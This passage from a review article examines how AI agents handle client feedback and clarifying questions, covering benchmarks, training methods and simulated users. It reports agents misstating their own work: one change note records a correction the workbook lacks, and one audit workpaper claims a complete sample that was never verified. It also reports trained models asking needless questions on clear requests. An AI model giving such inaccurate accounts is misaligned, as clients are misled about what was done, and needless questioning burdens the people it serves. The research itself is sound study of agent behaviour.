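| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

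The final score was lower in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project. This may not mean that the work got worse, because the two scores use different criteria. For the final package, the grader reuses 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria and adds others on whether the files agree with each other and whether the client can use the whole package. A serious enough fault can also reduce the final score to zero. GLM 5.2 scored zero on one project, and without that project the difference between its two scores would be about 15 points.

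The added criteria don't seem to explain the gap, since the systems generally did better on them. The systems averaged 50.9–73.0 for agreement between files and 56.1–74.3 for the package as a whole, but 38.1–65.7 for the quality of individual files. The grader judges individual files by the project's final requirements, so a system that didn't update them after feedback would score lower. The reused criteria may also have been harder than the rest, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

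### Following a corrected payment through the files

One of the projects is an investor's financial review of a manufacturing group. Partway through, new feedback corrects a payment for 2026 from 48.415 million yuan to 42.492 million.

The correction should go into the schedule of capital spending first, because later calculations use its figures. The results of those calculations should then change, along with any passage in the report or the management presentation that relies on them. GLM 5.2 wrote the correct amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule, so the calculation still included about 5.9 million yuan that the company didn't have to pay. The note could make the mistake harder to catch, because a client reading it would reasonably assume the agent had made the correction.

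The audit project suggests that systems commonly fail to carry revisions through to related work. All seven systems met the four criteria that directly addressed the reviewers' comments. Only four passed a check on whether the changes had reached the related work, and only one passed a check on whether a reader could trace them across the files. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wrote in its summary that nobody had verified whether the records under audit were complete, but it still claimed a complete sample in its detailed workpaper for the same control.

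In the interior design project, the client decided to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the new requirement but still listed the decision to keep the dressing table as current. Anyone ordering furniture from these files could buy the wrong piece.

Working on the same files for a long time can also help, because a model can recover from an earlier failure, which a one-shot task doesn't allow. In an investigation of suspicious payments, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it didn't submit a required workbook. It noticed the omission during the third subtask and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows of transactions, because its later analysis depended on it. Its final package scored 84.1, the highest of the seven systems on that project.

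Liu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs. Each system also contributed only one result per project. A language model graded the results and agreed with experts on 93.3% of 478 decisions, but those decisions covered only GPT-5.6 Sol's final packages for three projects.

### Feedback during coding

Coding benchmarks can measure more precisely how much piecemeal requirements hurt an agent's performance, because the same tests can grade a program however the agent learned what to build. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns 75 coding tasks with complete instructions into conversations. A simulated user starts with a brief request. Whenever the agent reports back, the user looks through its code, points out problems and adds requirements, usually one at a time.

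Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the instructions at the start, but only 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Both took more than three times as many steps in conversation.

Most of the failures had little to do with missing information. Both models eventually addressed more than 90% of a task's goals on average, according to a model that reviewed their code. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts by all the models they tested. About a third of the labels were for requirements that the agent understood but implemented with faulty code, and another third were for requirements it was told about but never implemented. Misunderstandings accounted for about 14%. A small share were regressions, in which a new request led the agent to break something that had worked. About 12% came from a flaw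 in the benchmark, because the simulated user never mentioned the requirement.

Both models did modestly better when the user gave the requirements in fewer messages. With about four messages instead of seven, GPT-5.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks rather than 25.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% rather than 22.7%. These gains amount to three and five tasks, so they could be due to chance. Both models still did much worse than with complete instructions, so splitting the requirements across even a few messages appears to hurt performance a lot.

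*SWE-Together* replays recorded coding sessions with a simulated user and measures how much correction agents need. Its 109 tasks were drawn from 11,260 sessions. It counts each explicit correction as 1 and each hint that something is wrong as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.38 per run and succeeded in 63% of runs, while MiniMax-2.7 averaged 2.17 and succeeded in 40%.

Across seven models, those that received more corrections tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.92). We would expect this if weaker agents make more mistakes, so it doesn't show whether correcting them helps. The researchers report no runs in which the user stayed silent, so we can't tell how many successes depended on the corrections.

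### How much do comments raise completion?

Yi and colleagues, who work at Upwork, compared agents' results before and after comments from freelancers. They used 322 small, fixed-price jobs that clients had posted and paid for on the site. Experienced freelancers wrote five to 20 criteria for each job. Three agents then attempted the jobs, and a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and explained why. If an agent failed a job, it usually got these comments and a second attempt.

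The completion rate rose from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. On their second attempt, the agents completed 18–23% of the jobs they had failed.

These gains probably overstate the effect of the comments. As Yi and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't give the agents a second attempt without comments, so we don't know how many of the failed jobs the agents would have completed anyway. The agents also retried only failed jobs, so the completion rate couldn't go down, even if comments would have led agents to spoil work that was already acceptable.

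The comments were also narrower than a real client's. They concerned the same criteria used to decide whether the second attempt passed, which the agent has from the start under the published procedure. The freelancers who wrote the comments hadn't seen the original clients' messages. The agent therefore learned which known requirements it had missed, but not what the client had come to want after seeing the draft.

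Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise each chatbot answer twice, once with a comment on what was wrong and once without. In one experiment, the researchers planted an error in each answer. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 95.6% of the time with the comment and 86.3% without. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed it 77.9% of the time with the comment and 42.7% without.

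With comments from real conversations, the rates were 89% and 70% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 53% and 26% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable because the automatic check of whether the model had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human judgements. Agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

If freelance jobs are similar, a second attempt without comments would have produced part of Upwork's gain, and the comments would have added the rest. But chatbot answers are much shorter than most professional deliverables, so these experiments don't show how much of the 11–14 points came from each. Even good comments don't always work. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models struggle to fully take in outside feedback. It ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of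 the reasoning, but did not find the cause.

### Grading work when the target changes

A fixed rubric makes attempts easy to compare, but feedback can legitimately change what counts as a good result after the rubric is written. In the valuation example, a single figure is acceptable until the client sees it and decides she would rather have a range. If the rubric requires a range from the beginning, the analyst loses marks on the first draft for failing to predict the client's preference, but if it never mentions a range, the analyst gets no credit for doing what the client asked.

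The four main benchmarks handle this differently.

| Benchmark | When the client comments | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| UpBench | After a failed first attempt | The same criteria before and after the comments |
| SWE-Interact | When the agent reports back | The original task's tests and criteria, whose requirements the user reveals gradually |
| *SWE-Together* | After the agent's turn, if the work calls for it | A rubric written in advance that includes requirements from later in the session |
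| DeliverBench | At scheduled points | For a subtask, what the agent could know then; for the final package, the requirements at the end |

UpBench and SWE-Interact avoid the problem by keeping the target fixed. The simulated user in SWE-Interact adds requirements throughout the conversation, but they all come from the original task. This allows a clean comparison with the one-shot version, but the user never learns anything from seeing the program.

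*SWE-Together* includes requirements that real users added later, but some of these may have been reactions to what the original agent did. If a new agent works differently, the simulated user may never mention them, and the agent could lose marks for requirements it was never told about. The simulated users conveyed only about 71–74% of the original requests, perhaps partly because the agents had already done some of the rest.

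Work from the original session can also fail the rubric. Only 73 of 93 reference solutions passed. About 35% of the missed goals concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which the code alone can't show. Others were missed because the solutions themselves were faulty.

DeliverBench handles planned changes best. It penalises a final package that still follows the old requirements, but not a first draft that fails to anticipate later feedback. *UserSWE* (2026), a set of 72 coding tasks, instead reruns its tests after every turn, which can show when an agent broke something that had worked. The set is small partly because the repeated testing is expensive.

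None of these benchmarks fully handles a client whose reaction to a particular draft creates a new requirement. In DeliverBench, the lenders' questions depend on what the agent wrote, but the criteria and their weights are the same for every system. The criteria presumably have to cover in general terms whether the agent dealt with the questions. If a question led the agent to a better way of structuring the loan, the rubric might have no criterion that rewards it.

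A simulated client could add criteria during the project, but different agents would then be working toward different targets. A dull draft might prompt fewer new requests than an ambitious one and so be easier to finish. Another option is to drop the rubric and have a grader judge which final version is better, but the grader would need to know what the client said. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a language model pairs of revised answers without the comment that had prompted the revision. In each pair, only the revision made with the comment had fixed the planted error. The grader preferred the correct version in 80.9% of pairs from the smaller model but only 54.6% of pairs from the larger one. A grader who had seen only the engineering client's first message might likewise prefer a memo with one clear figure to one with the range she later asked for.

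## Does training with simulated users make models ask better questions?

Training with simulated users generally makes small models ask more useful questions, at least when researchers test them with simulated users. In two experiments, real people also rated trained models higher than untrained ones. But the models don't always learn when a question is unnecessary. After training, one model asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. Most of the experiments used short conversations, so they are weak evidence about long professional jobs.

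### A training loop with somebody to ask

Training uses much the same set-up as a clarification benchmark. The agent gets a vague request and can question a simulated user who has the complete one. The reward is a grader's score for the result, often combined with a judgement of the conversation.

With a simulated user, asking a question can increase the agent's reward, which it wouldn't do in one-shot training. If the engineering company's client answers, the agent can value the right thing and get a higher reward than an agent that guessed wrong. A simulated user also replies in seconds, so training doesn't have to wait for a person.

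Sun and colleagues call their version PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation. The reward is the task score plus two adjustments. The agent gains 0.05 if the user can easily answer every question it asks, but loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one the user would have to research. It gains another 0.05 for respecting the user's preferences about the conversation, such as not being asked questions, and loses points for ignoring them.

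Suppose a valuation gets a task score of 0.8. If the agent asked one easy question and respected the client's preferences, the reward is 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9. If it still respected her preferences but asked her to dig out ten years of old contracts, the reward is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.35. The training algorithm limits the total to between 0 and 1, so an agent with a perfect result gets no extra reward for a good question, and the main reason to ask is that the answer improves the work.

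### Which question earned the reward?

Suppose the agent asks the client what the partners have to decide, whether the forecast is still accurate, and whether she would like the figures in thousands. The memo then gets full marks. The score doesn't show that the question about thousands made no difference, so an update that reinforces the whole conversation equally makes all three questions more likely. This is the credit assignment problem. The useless question will also appear in failed conversations, so its credit should average out over many rollouts, but long conversations need more rollouts.

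PPP gives each conversation a single score and relies on this averaging. Rewarding each turn for the progress it makes can work badly, even though it sounds fairer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments in which an agent talks to a simulated user, for instance to book travel or to guess what the user is thinking of. In the guessing game, only the right guess is rewarded, so a question that rules out half the possibilities gets nothing. When each turn received only its own reward, training quickly collapsed.

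The best of the four schemes they compared gave every turn in a conversation the same credit and scored the conversation as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first turn, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early progress count for more. If γ is 0.8, a correct guess is worth 0.8 on the second turn and 0.33 on the sixth. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.565 across the environments with this scheme, compared with 0.508 when the researchers simply added up the rewards.

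A judge can also score each question as soon as the agent asks it. In SpeakRL, Acikgoz and colleagues train the agent to put its private reasoning and its question between different markers, so that software can find the question. A language model then rates the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. This rewards each question immediately, but a well-phrased question can earn a high reward even if the answer doesn't help.

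Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate what a reply leads to. They continue the conversation with a simulated user and define the reply's value as

average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

where R is the quality of the final result plus a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty of up to 1 for length. Simulating every conversation to its end would be expensive, so they look only a few turns ahead and consider two turns a good compromise.

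In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. Another reply asks which method of splitting the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on the task result alone, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When Wu and colleagues simulated the following turns, the question scored much higher.

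Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, instead train a second model, called a critic, to judge each turn. The critic can see the reference solution, which the agent can't. It learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, by assigning values to turns so that the better conversation gets the higher total. The value of a reply with L tokens is

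A = (1/L) · Σ log(p_critic / p_start)

where p_critic is the probability the critic gives to each token and p_start is the probability it gave before training. The agent then drafts 16 replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and training makes replies from the top half more likely than replies from the bottom half.

Small choices in this method matter a lot. Without the division by L, the agent's replies got shorter and shorter, and it succeeded on 3.6% of programming tasks, compared with 40.4% for the full method. With a critic without access to the reference solution, it succeeded on 31.2%, less than the 34.4% for a simpler method with no critic. Judging individual questions may therefore make the agent worse if the critic has no information about what the user wants.

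### How much the work improved

The table gives one result from each method, measured with simulated users.

| Source and method | Model | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Code that passes tests | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, SWEET-RL | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Functions that pass all tests | 22.4% | 40.4% |
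| Qian and colleagues, UserRL | Qwen3, 4 billion | Average score in eight environments | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Acikgoz and colleagues, SpeakRL | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Bookings and similar tasks completed | 25.6% | 46.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, PPP | Seed-OSS, 36 billion | Accuracy in finding the code to change (0–100) | 38.6 | 56.3 |

A model can get better results by improving at the task itself, so better results don't prove that its questions improved. When Sun and colleagues rewarded their model only for task success, it became just as accurate. The stronger evidence for PPP is its proactivity score, which rose from 43.7 to 75.6 on the programming task and from 37.6 to 47.7 on the research task. The average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the model asked more easy ones. Questions that the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then rarer, which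 suggests that the model started asking more often before it learned which questions to ask.

Access to a user can matter about as much as training. The SWEET-RL study uses the ColBench benchmark, in which an agent gets a rough description of a Python function and can talk to a simulated collaborator for up to ten rounds. The collaborator can see the correct code but explains it only in words. The untrained model succeeded on 6.9% of tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could talk first, and training added another 18 percentage points.

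Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving their model a user to ask didn't improve its results before training. This may be because ColBench is a conversation from the start, whereas their agent had to decide to stop searching the code and ask. Before training, it asked in only half of its sessions with vague requests.

ColBench also has a web design task in which the simulated collaborator's role is closer to commenting on drafts than to answering questions. The agent submits a page, and the collaborator describes how it differs from a reference page. The trained model's final pages were closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, up from 33.8% before training. This suggests that the same kind of training can improve revision, although the collaborator's requirements never change.

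Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline, but this is a relative figure. In absolute terms, compared with an untrained model that had been told to ask questions, the trained model scored 1.8 points higher on documents, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on maths. The judge's interactivity ratings rose far more, from 62 to 92 on documents, but the training reward included such a rating, so the rise mostly confirms that the training worked as intended.

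In UserRL, travel bookings account for nearly half of the test cases and about three-quarters of the smaller model's gain. Qian and colleagues kept three environments out of training. One of them is the best test of clarifying questions, because the agent has to find out what a user with a vague task wants. There, the smaller model's score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81, slightly below the score of an untrained model eight times its size. With 40 test cases, the improvement could be chance.

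SpeakRL is better evidence that questions themselves help, since its reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task. Conversations also shortened from an average of 8.1 turns to 5.8. But a model trained with a simpler method, to prefer dialogues that included the necessary questions, completed 45.7% of tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 46.2% with SpeakRL. The improvement therefore probably comes more from the examples of good questions than from reinforcement learning.

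### Do the gains survive a change of user?

An agent might learn to handle one simulator's habits rather than users in general. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5-Nano playing the user, and its accuracy stayed between 54.7 and 58.1 when four other models took that role. Qian and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B as the user and tested with GPT-4o, so all their main results come from tests with a different simulator from the one used in training. Training with GPT-4o as well generally raised the scores further, perhaps because the agents became familiar with the simulator used in the test.

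SpeakRL and SWEET-RL give no comparable evidence. SpeakRL drew its training and test dialogues from the same set, and acknowledges that this may limit how well its results generalise. SWEET-RL tested its agents only with simulated collaborators.

CollabLLM includes the largest study with people. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 online workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the untrained model with a prompt to be proactive, or the trained model. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants rated their document 9 or 10 in 56.9% of cases with the trained model and 39.3% with the untrained one.

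This is good evidence that people liked working with the trained assistant, but weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because participants judged their own documents. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so an assistant couldn't score better by finishing in fewer. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given, though there were similar complaints about the model with the proactive prompt.

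Participants in Sun and colleagues' user study rated the trained agent 3.75 overall on average, compared with 3.45 for the untrained agent and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained and untrained agents solved almost the same share of problems, at 71% and 70%, while GPT-5 solved 85%. The trained agent's higher rating than the untrained agent's therefore probably reflects the conversation more than the result.

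However, the participants could see the full problem description and a correct solution. Much like the simulated user, they already knew the answers, so the study doesn't show how the agent would cope with a client who hasn't decided what she wants. The agent also asked people more hard questions than the other two did, even though training penalized these heavily. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's poor estimates of how much effort an answer takes.

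Qian and colleagues report that their trained models did better with people than with GPT-4o in two guessing games. In one game, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with GPT-4o. But people gave more generous hints, while GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". There are no results for untrained models playing with people, so the higher scores show only that people were easier to play with.

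### Do models learn when not to ask?

If training rewards questions but includes few complete requests, a model can learn to ask every time. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving both ambiguous and clear questions about written passages to the model they had trained on coding conversations. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. If 90 of every 100 requests were clear, the trained model would ask about 25 needless questions and five useful ones, compared with about nine and two before training.

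PPP did better, perhaps because its training data included complete requests. Sun and colleagues added one precise version of a task for every 12 vague versions. The share of sessions in which the agent asked something rose from 50% to 100% on vague programming requests and stayed low on precise ones. This resembles the maths experiment in which models learned to admit ignorance from a small proportion of unanswerable problems, although here the clear cases were the rare ones. Sun and colleagues didn't vary the proportion, so we can't be sure that it kept the share low on precise requests.

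After training, the agent's success rate at fixing code fell from 55.8% to about 53% on the original problems, which were complete and precise. Training had covered only finding the relevant functions, so the drop may have come from that narrow focus rather than from learning to ask questions.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that SpeakRL's reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. As they describe it, the formatting part of the reward also gives full marks only if the output contains both reasoning and a question, so an agent that rightly decides not to ask can lose points. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't ask endlessly in these tests, but the tests were full of ambiguous requests.

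ColBench's tasks all leave out details, so they can't test whether an agent would ask needless questions about a clear request. UserRL's scoring discourages delay by favouring early progress, but its main results don't compare clear and vague versions of the same request.

### From short conversations to long professional jobs

The conversations in these experiments are far shorter than most professional projects. ColBench allows ten rounds to produce up to 50 lines of Python or a web page of about 100 lines, and the average SpeakRL conversation ends after six turns. In longer jobs, it is harder to tell which question helped. An analyst may ask a question on Monday, and the answer may matter only when the client reads the memo on Friday, after hundreds of other steps.

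The solutions to the credit problem are also harder to apply when each turn involves more work. CollabLLM's method looks two turns ahead, which takes little compute when a turn is a paragraph. If a turn involves an hour of work on a spreadsheet, the method would have to simulate several versions of that hour for every reply it evaluates. SWEET-RL avoids this by learning from recorded conversations, and its critic could use the finished deliverables that often come with converted tasks as references. But a critic given only one good answer might give a low score to a question that would have led to a different good answer.

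Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to longer tasks. Sun and colleagues trained an agent to find functions, then gave it 100 vague requests that also required fixing the code. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and its average number of questions per session rose from 0.1 to 1.8. The improvement in success rate is modest, and the tasks differ only partly from the training.

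SWEET-RL also raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 35.0% to 45.6%, using the same recorded conversations. The gain was smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model's 18 points, possibly because a weaker model had produced the recordings. Training the larger model to imitate the successful recordings lowered its success rate to 31.9%. A developer training a leading model this way may therefore need new conversations, which cost more.

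A more recent study, *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), used professional tasks, but only for testing. It turned GDPval tasks into conversations with a simulated user who starts with a vague goal of about ten words and becomes more specific as the agent asks questions. Once the agent stops asking, it must pick the real task from 15 detailed descriptions, 14 of which are altered versions of it. The agent doesn't have to produce the deliverable.

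Fourteen models picked the right description 27.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 40.0%. Models that perform GDPval tasks better were also better at finding out what the work was, but GDPval performance explained only 43% of the differences in how highly the models ranked the right description.

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, but on a shopping task in which the agent has to find out which product a simulated customer wants. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct choices from 15.2% to 23.6%. The model also became less overconfident. It was confident but wrong in 18.8% of conversations, down from 53.0%, and wrong but uncertain in 57.5%, up from 32.0%. This could be more useful to a real client than the gain in correct choices, provided the agent tells her it is unsure.

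The gain is less convincing on a separate test with five products and a more specific opening request. People who took the agent's role chose correctly 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the trained model and 26.6% for the untrained one. When Dai and colleagues gave other models the transcripts of the people's conversations, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could work out the answer from a good conversation but couldn't conduct one, and this training is supposed to teach them to do that. Dai and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the improvement on shopping would carry over to professional tasks or larger models.

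## How closely do simulated clients resemble real ones?

Simulated clients tend to be more polite and forthcoming than people, especially after an agent makes a mistake. In an experiment with planning tasks, people who received a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

This difference between simulated and real users, called the simulator gap, can distort both test scores and training. When researchers trained a writing assistant with a language model playing the user, the assistant's scores in simulation rose sharply, but people liked it no better than the original. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages. The people in these studies were recruits given a role to play or a topic to write about, not clients with their own projects.

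### People and a simulator in the same role

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the comparison using Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and some incomplete records. An "operator" has notes on conditions missing from the records, such as a vehicle that must return early. The operator answers only specific questions, so asking whether there are "any other constraints" reveals nothing. If the operator rejects the agent's first plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

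Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They weren't experts in the work, so Tang and colleagues gave them notes on what an expert would know, a check of each plan against the true conditions, and an optional helper that pointed to the relevant note for a question. The simulated operator was a language model with the same notes and rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent with both the human and simulated operators.

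People's replies averaged 24.2 characters, excluding spaces and punctuation, compared with 35.1 for the simulator's. The bigger difference was in how they responded to a wrong plan. A person might say only that the plan wouldn't work, whereas the simulator usually gave the reason, for example that vehicle 1 had to be back by ten. The agent could then fix the plan without asking anything.

But the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out more often when it worked with the simulator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions). After revisions, the rates were 6.1% and 7.6%, a difference too small to mean much. People may have helped the agent early on by disclosing slightly more notes per reply (1.36 compared with 1.24), but the study doesn't establish the cause.

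### How a solver identifies the facts worth asking about

Each Ask2Decide task is a mathematical planning problem, so a solver, a program that finds the best plan under given rules, can work out how much each missing fact matters. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The solver then looks for the plan that does least badly whether or not the fact holds:

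regret = smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

Suppose the shortest delivery routes total 100 km, or 120 km if one driver has to finish early. An agent that doesn't know whether the driver has to finish early could choose the 100 km plan, which fails completely if so. The 120 km plan is safer because it works either way, but it is 20% longer than necessary if the driver can stay, so the regret is 0.2. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask.

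A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so an agent should ask about that price.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, learning that each ride is limited to 25 minutes makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but an agent that knows all the other facts has a regret of 0.141 without it. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if it matters in either situation.

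The tasks also include "twins", facts that resemble relevant ones but don't change the best plan in either situation. For example, vehicle 1's early return affects the shared-ride plan, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 doesn't. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often.

This method requires a task with a precise goal and rules. No solver could calculate how much the partners in the valuation example care about getting a range.

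### Calibrating a simulator to people's replies

Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a second simulated operator, CalOp. They measured how often people did things like reject a plan without explanation or answer in a word or two. At each turn, a program picks a type of reply at random, weighted by the rates from nine of the participants. A language model then selects the notes the agent asked about and writes a reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

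After a wrong plan, CalOp withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies, close to people's 43%. To compare CalOp with the ordinary simulator on 11 such measures, Tang and colleagues divided each simulator's difference from the human figure by the human figure. For withholding the fact, the result was 0.12 for CalOp and 0.84 for the ordinary simulator. The averages over all 11 measures were 0.213 and 0.395, so calibration removed nearly half the gap. However, about half of the human replies in this comparison came from the nine participants whose behaviour had set CalOp's rates, and Tang and colleagues caution that the average is not a test on new people.

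CalOp also made few factual mistakes. When the researchers asked it about single notes, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

The agent's final plans were about as good with either simulator as with people. The average loss was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the ordinary simulator, and the margins of error overlapped. Tang and colleagues compared final plans here, but an agent's main score on the benchmark depends on its first plan.

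CalOp may differ most from people in how often the solver's first plan fails. In a later experiment on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was impossible on 16 with CalOp and 14 with the ordinary simulator. The rate with CalOp is about twice the rate with people on 22 of the same tasks. The later experiment used a different solver and additional checks on the operator's answers, so CalOp may not be the cause of the difference. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that first plans would fail as often with people as the benchmark's scores suggest.

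The table shows how four models did on all 43 tasks with CalOp as the operator. The fact columns count the facts that the operator disclosed before the first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
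| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

All four models planned much better when they had the facts from the start. The three that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, so it did no better than if it had asked indiscriminately.

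Rejections partly made up for poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions.

The sessions with people support the main finding that agents plan badly when they have to ask for the facts. When people played the operator, DeepSeek's first plan was impossible in 6.3% of cases if it got every fact at the start and in 32.9% if it had to ask. But no human operators worked with the other three models, so the ranking of the four models depends on the simulator.

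### Customers played by people and by language models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of customer service. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three people attempting each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent throughout.

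They compared the conversations on communication style, the amount of information in each message, clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a similarity score of about 48. Zhou and colleagues also compared how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. They combined all the measures into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably make better simulators.

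People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time and GPT-4o 1.0%. Simulators often supplied a name, email address and order number together, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. The researchers detected many of these features by searching for words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. Their measure of reactions to errors covers all of a customer's messages, even those that didn't follow an error.

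The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, up to 77.8%, so a developer who tested only with them would probably overestimate the agent. Simulators fine-tuned to imitate users produced lower rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to these simulators' difficulty following the role-playing instructions.

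Simulated customers' ratings were also a poor guide to people's. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher scores than people did for being human-like and for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check disagreed with people too. Of the conversations that failed the check, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either could be wrong in these cases, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong booking, and some τ-bench tasks contain errors. A customer can also be unhappy with an agent that left the database exactly as the benchmark required.

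The participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and they were acting out written instructions. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding, research or medical conversations.

### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Suh and colleagues tested this with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of a small assistant (3 billion parameters), changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Two other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

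The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn.

People preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time.

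Tests in simulation would have given a very different impression. With the role-played user, judges gave the untrained assistant an average of 68.5 out of 100 and the one trained with that user 88.5. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the role-played user scored 72.9, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with can therefore expose some of the problem before anyone recruits participants.

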